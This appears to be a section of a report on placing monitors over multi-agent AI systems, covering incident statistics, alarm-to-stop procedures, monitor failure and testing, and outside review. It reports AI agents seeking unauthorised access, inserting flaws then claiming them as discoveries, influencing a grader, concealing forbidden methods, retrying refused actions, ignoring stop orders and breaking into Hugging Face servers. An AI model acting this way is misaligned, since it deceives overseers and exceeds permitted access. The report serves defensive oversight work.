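Thirteen of the 21 come from the system card for Mythos Preview. The card describes 12 cases in enough detail to sort them by the first place where a monitor could have detected a problem. Nearly all 12 involved earlier versions of the model.

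| What the agent did | Cases | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sought or used access it hadn't been given | 5 | Tool calls |
| Published material where outsiders could read it | 2 | Tool calls |
| Stopped other people's evaluation jobs as well as the intended one | 1 | Tool calls |
| Tried to post a comment when told only to read | 1 | Tool calls |
| Added flaws to software it was inspecting, then reported them as discoveries | 1 | Tool calls |
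| Tried to influence the model that was grading its work | 1 | Reasoning, then the submitted work |
| Concealed that it had obtained an answer by a forbidden method | 1 | Reasoning |

METR doesn't say on its web page which 13 incidents it used, so it may not have counted all 12 of these. The other 31 incidents and at least one from Mythos Preview therefore can't be sorted on this basis, which makes at least 32 of the 44. METR publishes its full database in an appendix to its *Frontier Risk Report* but warns that the public material on many incidents is very limited.

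Ten of the 12 cases (83%) first became visible in tool calls. That fits the assumed coverage of 0.90, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%. On a generous reading, four of the 12 (33%) would also have left a sign in the finished work, such as the added flaws, which a checker could find by comparing the software with the original. That share is close to the assumed 0.40 and just as uncertain.

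In one of the ten, the tool-call monitor was running and worked. Claude Code's classifier refused an action, the agent acknowledged that the refusal was right but then tried the action again in a different form, and the classifier refused that attempt too.

None of the 12 cases first became visible in an orchestrator's plan. This is weak evidence about the assumed 0.30, because most of the cases involve one agent doing a job for one person, with no orchestrator to monitor. METR also collected only cases in which an agent acted against the user's intention, which excludes honest mistakes like the load-test deletion and harmful requests that an agent carries out faithfully. The orchestrator's view should help most in those excluded cases.

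METR notes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This conclusion is about coverage. The signs were there, but a monitor might still have failed to recognize them. The conclusion also partly reflects how the incidents were selected, since one that left no visible sign would never have reached METR, which acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much worse cases. The same bias favors tool calls in the table, because people tend to find incidents in the places they check.

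Better records would make the test more useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare have formal reporting systems that collect extensive data on accidents and near-misses, so investigators can study them in aggregate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and record which safeguards were active. If companies also recorded the first visible sign of each incident and the monitor that could have read it, a few hundred entries would be enough to replace guesses about coverage with reasonable estimates.

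The invented company can start with its own incidents. It should include those from ordinary use, because short tests can miss the worst behavior. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, and the most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use.

### Recommended placements

Control evaluations and trusted monitoring matter when the company can't assume that its agents are well-meaning. In a control evaluation, developers set a model to misbehave while the monitors watch it. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers think is safe watches a stronger one. Both are reasons to place monitors where the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its actions.

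The recommendations below cover three kinds of system. The small one runs about ten jobs a day, and people can undo nearly everything it does. The medium one is the invented system. A system with any number of agents is high-risk if they can cause severe or irreversible harm, for example by moving large sums of money or running hacking tests.

| Place | Small | Medium | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
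| Orchestrator | The person who requested the job reads the plan | A model compares the plan and delegations with the user's request | The same, with software that starts only approved subagents |
| Subagents and messages | A log | Rules that compare records across jobs | The same, plus a reasoning monitor |
| Tool calls | Limited credentials, fixed rules, and a person's approval for deletions | The same, plus a classifier for calls that the rules leave undecided | A blocking monitor on every route, which fails closed |
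| Final outputs | The requester checks every one | Automatic tests, and a person reads a sample | Automatic tests that must pass before held-back effects go ahead |
| Record | Stored out of the agents' reach | A model reads every trace overnight | A model reads it as the agents work, and people are on call |

In the small system, people can do most of the reading. Reading ten plans a day at two minutes each takes about 20 minutes. A classifier on all 2,000 daily tool calls would raise about eight false alarms a day, while a harmful job would occur once in 100 days. A company whose agent product already includes a classifier should leave it on, but limiting the agent's credentials will probably help more. A small system with a powerful credential, like the one PocketOS's agent found, belongs in the third column.

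The medium system should start with the gateway and its fixed rules, because every later monitor at the tool calls depends on them. The check at the orchestrator should come next, because it is cheap and can detect harmful combinations that individual calls don't reveal. With rules settling 85% of the calls, all three monitors together raise about 33 false alarms a day, which take roughly an hour to read. Under the original assumptions, they would catch between 75% and 86% of harmful jobs. If the company can afford only one extra model, it should use that model for the orchestrator's check, so that the two blocking monitors run on different models.

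An 86% catch rate is too low for a high-risk system. To reach 99%, the company would need a fourth monitor that caught 93% of what the other three missed, with misses independent of theirs. Few companies could build such a monitor, and fewer could show that it met those requirements. When Anthropic gave outside users access to Mythos Preview, it urged them not to deploy the model where its reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm, and said it didn't expect auto mode to eliminate the risk.

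Limiting what a missed job can do is a better use of effort. Such limits include narrower credentials, payment caps and a one-week delay on deletions. Suppose they prevent damage from nine out of ten harmful jobs, and from the same share of those the monitors miss. With the same three monitors and 73 harmful jobs a year, the number that do damage unnoticed falls from ten to one.

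## From alarm to stop, and testing that it works

The calculation in the last section assumes that catching a harmful job also stops it. That is true when a blocking monitor refuses a call, but most other alarms go to a person, who has to understand the alarm, decide what to do and then halt the agents.

Suppose subagent 7 writes a script to delete the 4,312 accounts instead of deleting them with one command. The script deletes 100 at a time, the most the gateway allows without a person's approval, and the subagent schedules it to run on the build server once a minute. It deletes the first batch at 10:41 and has deleted 1,000 accounts by 10:50, when the reasoning monitor raises an alarm because the subagent has written that some of these customers ordered something last spring.

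### Who receives the alarm, and who may act on it

The alarm should go to the on-call engineer, who can stop the agents, and to the employee who asked for the clean-up. Both need to see the user's request, the delegation, the exact command, the number of accounts deleted so far and a list of everything still running for the job. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted, and should protect the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure. The alarm page should therefore take the command from the gateway's log and clearly label any explanation from the agent.

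The engineer should be able to pause a job without asking anyone. A mistaken pause loses a few minutes of the agents' work, while each minute of delay here loses 100 accounts. Restarting needs more care, and whoever approves it should be able to explain what caused the alarm. OpenAI's response leaders couldn't have explained it when the hacking tests resumed on July 7, because they didn't yet know about the message board. OpenAI has since said it will settle in advance who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

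Permission to resume must also come through a channel that agents can't write to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorization to continue, and it did.

The engineer should normally pause only the job that triggered the alarm. If each of the invented system's 33 or so daily false alarms paused everything for 30 minutes, all the agents would be idle for more than 16 hours a day. Pausing only the job concerned would delay the average job by about five minutes. Pausing the whole system makes sense for a few kinds of alarm, such as one showing that agents have gained control of a shared service.

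### What has to stop

If the engineer halts only the orchestrator at 10:50, the build server will keep starting the script every minute, and the last accounts will disappear at 11:24. Other parts of the job will also keep running.

| Still active after the orchestrator halts | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Subagents working on other parts of the job | The software that runs the sandboxes freezes them |
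| Delegations waiting for a free subagent | The service that starts subagents refuses them |
| The scheduled script | The build server suspends every task with the job's number |
| The job's temporary credentials | The gateway revokes them |
| A command that the database is already running | The database finishes or undoes it, then refuses the next one |

All five controls act from outside the agents, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop, as the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox did. The engineer also needs one command that triggers all five, since working through them by hand could easily take ten minutes, enough time to affect another 1,000 accounts. That command depends on the shared job number, so if the build server runs the script under its own name, a search for the job won't find the script.

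Freezing a sandbox is usually better than deleting it, because investigators can still examine the agent and the work can continue if the alarm was false. But some operations, such as moving records from one database to another, are dangerous to interrupt halfway, so the company should decide in advance how to stop each one safely.

Such a list can get long, as OpenAI found in July. In the first hours of July 20, its responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that everything running that family of research models had shut down. They then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

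Agents can also leave behind data that remains usable after they stop. On July 19, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, so after a serious incident a company should replace every credential the agents could have read and search the shared stores for copies.

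### Thirty minutes to decide

In August 2026 OpenAI published rules for alarms from its reasoning monitors, with two separate 30-minute limits. The company aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

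The second limit is the bigger change because it reverses the default. Under the new rule, an alert that responders had confirmed as real, like the one about the port sweep in June, would lead to a pause if OpenAI classed it as severe. The weak point is the word "false", because a responder could decide that a port sweep is normal in a hacking test and call the alert a false positive. Requiring a second person to agree with that judgment would help.

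A page also does nothing if nobody answers it. In August, OpenAI was already using paging but was still working on infrastructure to end a test when staff didn't respond within a short period, and on a tool to halt tests across the company by agent, task or type of work. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. In September, OpenAI announced another monitor, which samples a model's internal signals at every token. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, this monitor is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

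If detection and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, agents can work for an hour after the first sign of trouble. In the invented system, they make about 1,700 tool calls in that time. OpenAI's own timeline is more worrying. At 04:35 UTC on July 11, its agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face that was designed to expose a server's secrets. The server returned them three minutes later, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, the credentials were on the message board for other agents to use.

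In the wider attack, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one place to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers. A pause within an hour would have prevented most of that. A 30-minute rule is therefore useful against harm that builds up over hours, but no rule that requires a person to respond would have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

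When harm happens within minutes, software could pause the job as soon as a severe alarm fires and give people the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. In the invented example, pausing immediately at 10:50 saves 3,312 accounts, while letting the script run until the engineer finishes investigating at 11:20 leaves only 312 to save. Automatic pausing will occasionally stop a single job needlessly, but that seems well worth it for any job that is deleting customer data.

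The published times also suggest that detection isn't the slowest stage. Rein cites a case in which an OpenAI agent had reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The reviewer may have judged that it wasn't urgent, but a monitor twice as fast would have shortened the total time by less than 5%. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping its tests. These two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

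### When the monitor stops working

Suppose the blocking monitor on the invented system's tool calls is down 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. About 400 calls a day would then go ahead unchecked if the monitor fails open, or wait if it fails closed.

Failing open adds little risk if outages are unrelated to what the agents are doing. Under the last section's assumptions, the tool-call monitor stops about 55 harmful jobs a year, so losing it 1% of the time would let through roughly one more every two years. But agents can also cause outages. OpenAI's agents brought down the package service with their own traffic, and a runaway job could overload a monitor in the same way, which would make the monitor most likely to fail when the company most needed it.

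Failing closed is also more disruptive than the average downtime suggests if outages are long. A monitor that is down for 1% of the year could be down for three and a half days in a row. After a few hours without any agents, managers would probably tell someone to bypass the monitor, and the bypass might stay in place after the outage ends.

The company can make different choices for different calls. If only the classifier is down, the fixed rules can still settle 85% of the 400 calls. The right choice for the other 60 depends on the action.

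| Action | While the monitor is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests inside a sandbox | Goes ahead | The sandbox limits the effects, and a monitor can read the record later |
| Proposing a code change | Goes ahead, but nobody merges it | It has no effect until the merge |
| Deleting records, paying money or changing permissions | Waits | The damage may be permanent |
| Sending data outside the company | Waits | Nobody can recall a leak |
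| Restarting a crashed payment service | Goes ahead if it is on a short list of approved repairs | Waiting does harm of its own |

The case for failing open is strongest in the last row, but that row needs a narrow definition. "Emergency repairs" would be too broad, because subagent 7 could describe a deletion as one. The list should name the service and the exact command.

When the monitor comes back online, it should first check the calls that went ahead without it. The company also has to know that the monitor was down. A crashed classifier is easy to notice, but one that returns "allow" for everything looks healthy on a status page.

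### Testing the placement

Seeded test cases would expose that classifier within hours. A seeded case is a harmless action that resembles a harmful one, which the company plants to check whether the right monitor responds. The example company could create dummy customer accounts and marked files, then have a test subagent try every route on the company's map.

| Harmless test | Expected result |
|---|---|
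| Delete a dummy account with the database tool | The gateway holds the call |
| Delete one from the command line with the old password | The database refuses |
| Send a marked file out through the package store or the build server | The gateway raises an alarm |
| Leave a message for another subagent in the package store | The store refuses the write |
| Issue a delegation that goes beyond the user's request | The orchestrator's monitor rejects it |
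| Submit a report that cites a ticket that doesn't exist | The output check fails it |

Running 20 varied tests on each route would show whether a monitor can't see the route or sees it but misses some cases. If the monitor flags none of the 20, it almost certainly can't see that route, and rewording its instructions won't help. If it flags 16 or 17, it can see the route and has about the same recall as the classifier in Claude Code. Flagging all 20 would show only that its recall on cases like these is probably above 86%.

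Some tests can stay in place permanently. A tripwire is something no legitimate job needs, such as a fake administrator password in a configuration file, so any use of it is a strong sign of trouble. OpenAI plans to add tripwires to its research systems, along with automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work.

Seeded cases can test only the routes that somebody has listed, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a list can be incomplete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and in July it disclosed three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had not included. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which a better detector run on the original transcripts would not have found.

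Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is replay, a test in which a company runs its current monitors on records of past incidents. The breadth of the search is reassuring about coverage, but the result is weaker evidence of recall. A search that found only half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and Anthropic's staff already knew what those four looked like.

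The same problem affects OpenAI's estimate that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack. A company can reduce this problem by developing a monitor on half of its past incidents and testing it on the rest. Replay also can't show whether a monitor is switched on, which was OpenAI's actual problem in July.

Switching off one monitor at a time, in a copy of the system, measures how much the others depend on it and how often the monitors catch the same jobs. If the three monitors' misses were independent, switching off the one on tool calls would cut the share of harmful jobs caught from 86% to 45%, while switching off the orchestrator's would cut it only to 82%. To measure a difference that small, the company should run the same cases both times. The orchestrator's monitor would be the only one to catch about nine of 200 harmful test jobs. With 50 jobs, that number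 would fall to about two, which is too few to support a decision.

These tests can also reveal unexpected dependencies, such as an output check that reads a log written by the gateway and so fails when the gateway does. Switching off the classifier will also show whether deletions actually wait, which reading the configuration file can't confirm.

A separate drill should measure the time from alarm to stop. The company can start a job whose subagent schedules a script that writes the time to a test file every second, then trigger an alarm and let the on-call engineer respond. The last time in the file shows when the script stopped, which may be well after the engineer pressed the stop button. Recording when the alarm went off, when the engineer first looked at it and when they decided to stop the job shows which stage is slow. The engineer shouldn't know that it is a drill, and at least one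 drill should take place at three in the morning. The slowest result is more useful than the average, because a real incident may well come at a bad time.

Good test results won't stay valid for long. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that a company can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months. The invented company should repeat the tests with every new model and whenever its routes change.

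### What an outside judge needs to see

A company that tests its own monitors has an interest in the result. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is the most prominent recent outside attempt to judge a company's case, and it shows that such judgments depend heavily on what the reviewers can see.

In August Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, up from its previous rating of "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in hacking tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic based the "low" rating partly on the argument that monitoring and blocking would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. The contents list of Anthropic's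 report includes an appendix on internal monitoring, with sections on after-the-fact monitors, tests of those monitors, blocking measures and important limitations.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

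That last finding matters most for anyone who judges monitors from published documents, because the reviewers saw more than the public did and it lowered their opinion. Their evidence was thin, however, because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. It is a good reason to doubt the public account, but it doesn't give a recall figure or identify which placement is weak.

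Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes, mostly to wording, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review the risk assessment. Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, so it had more evidence available than METR's reviewers did.

Other reviews have had better access:

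| Review | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage risk, 2025 | The full report, an internal review, written answers and staff interviews |
| Four AI companies, early 2026 | Internal models with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about monitoring |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, July–August 2026 | The code, the monitors' instructions and settings, internal documents and about a dozen interviews |
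| Anthropic's August 2026 report | The internal version of the report |

The first two rows describe METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The third describes Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which is closest to what someone judging monitor placement needs. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks estimating what share of OpenAI's agent activity its monitors covered and assessing whether agents could in principle disable or subvert those monitors. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Estimating the share covered requires a count of what the agents do as well as what the monitors read, so a description of the monitors alone would not have been enough.

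An outside judge of the invented company's monitors would need at least:

- the route map, with the number of calls on each route and the number that a monitor read
- each monitor's instructions, alarm threshold and behavior when it fails
- the results of all seeded tests, including the misses
- the times of the alarm, the decision and the final stop for every serious alert
- permission to run tests that the company hasn't seen in advance.

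The judge also needs the right to publish. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR had agreed to review the August report before this arrangement began. Wider access doesn't guarantee that readers can check the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the pace of research, not monitoring. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't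 discuss.
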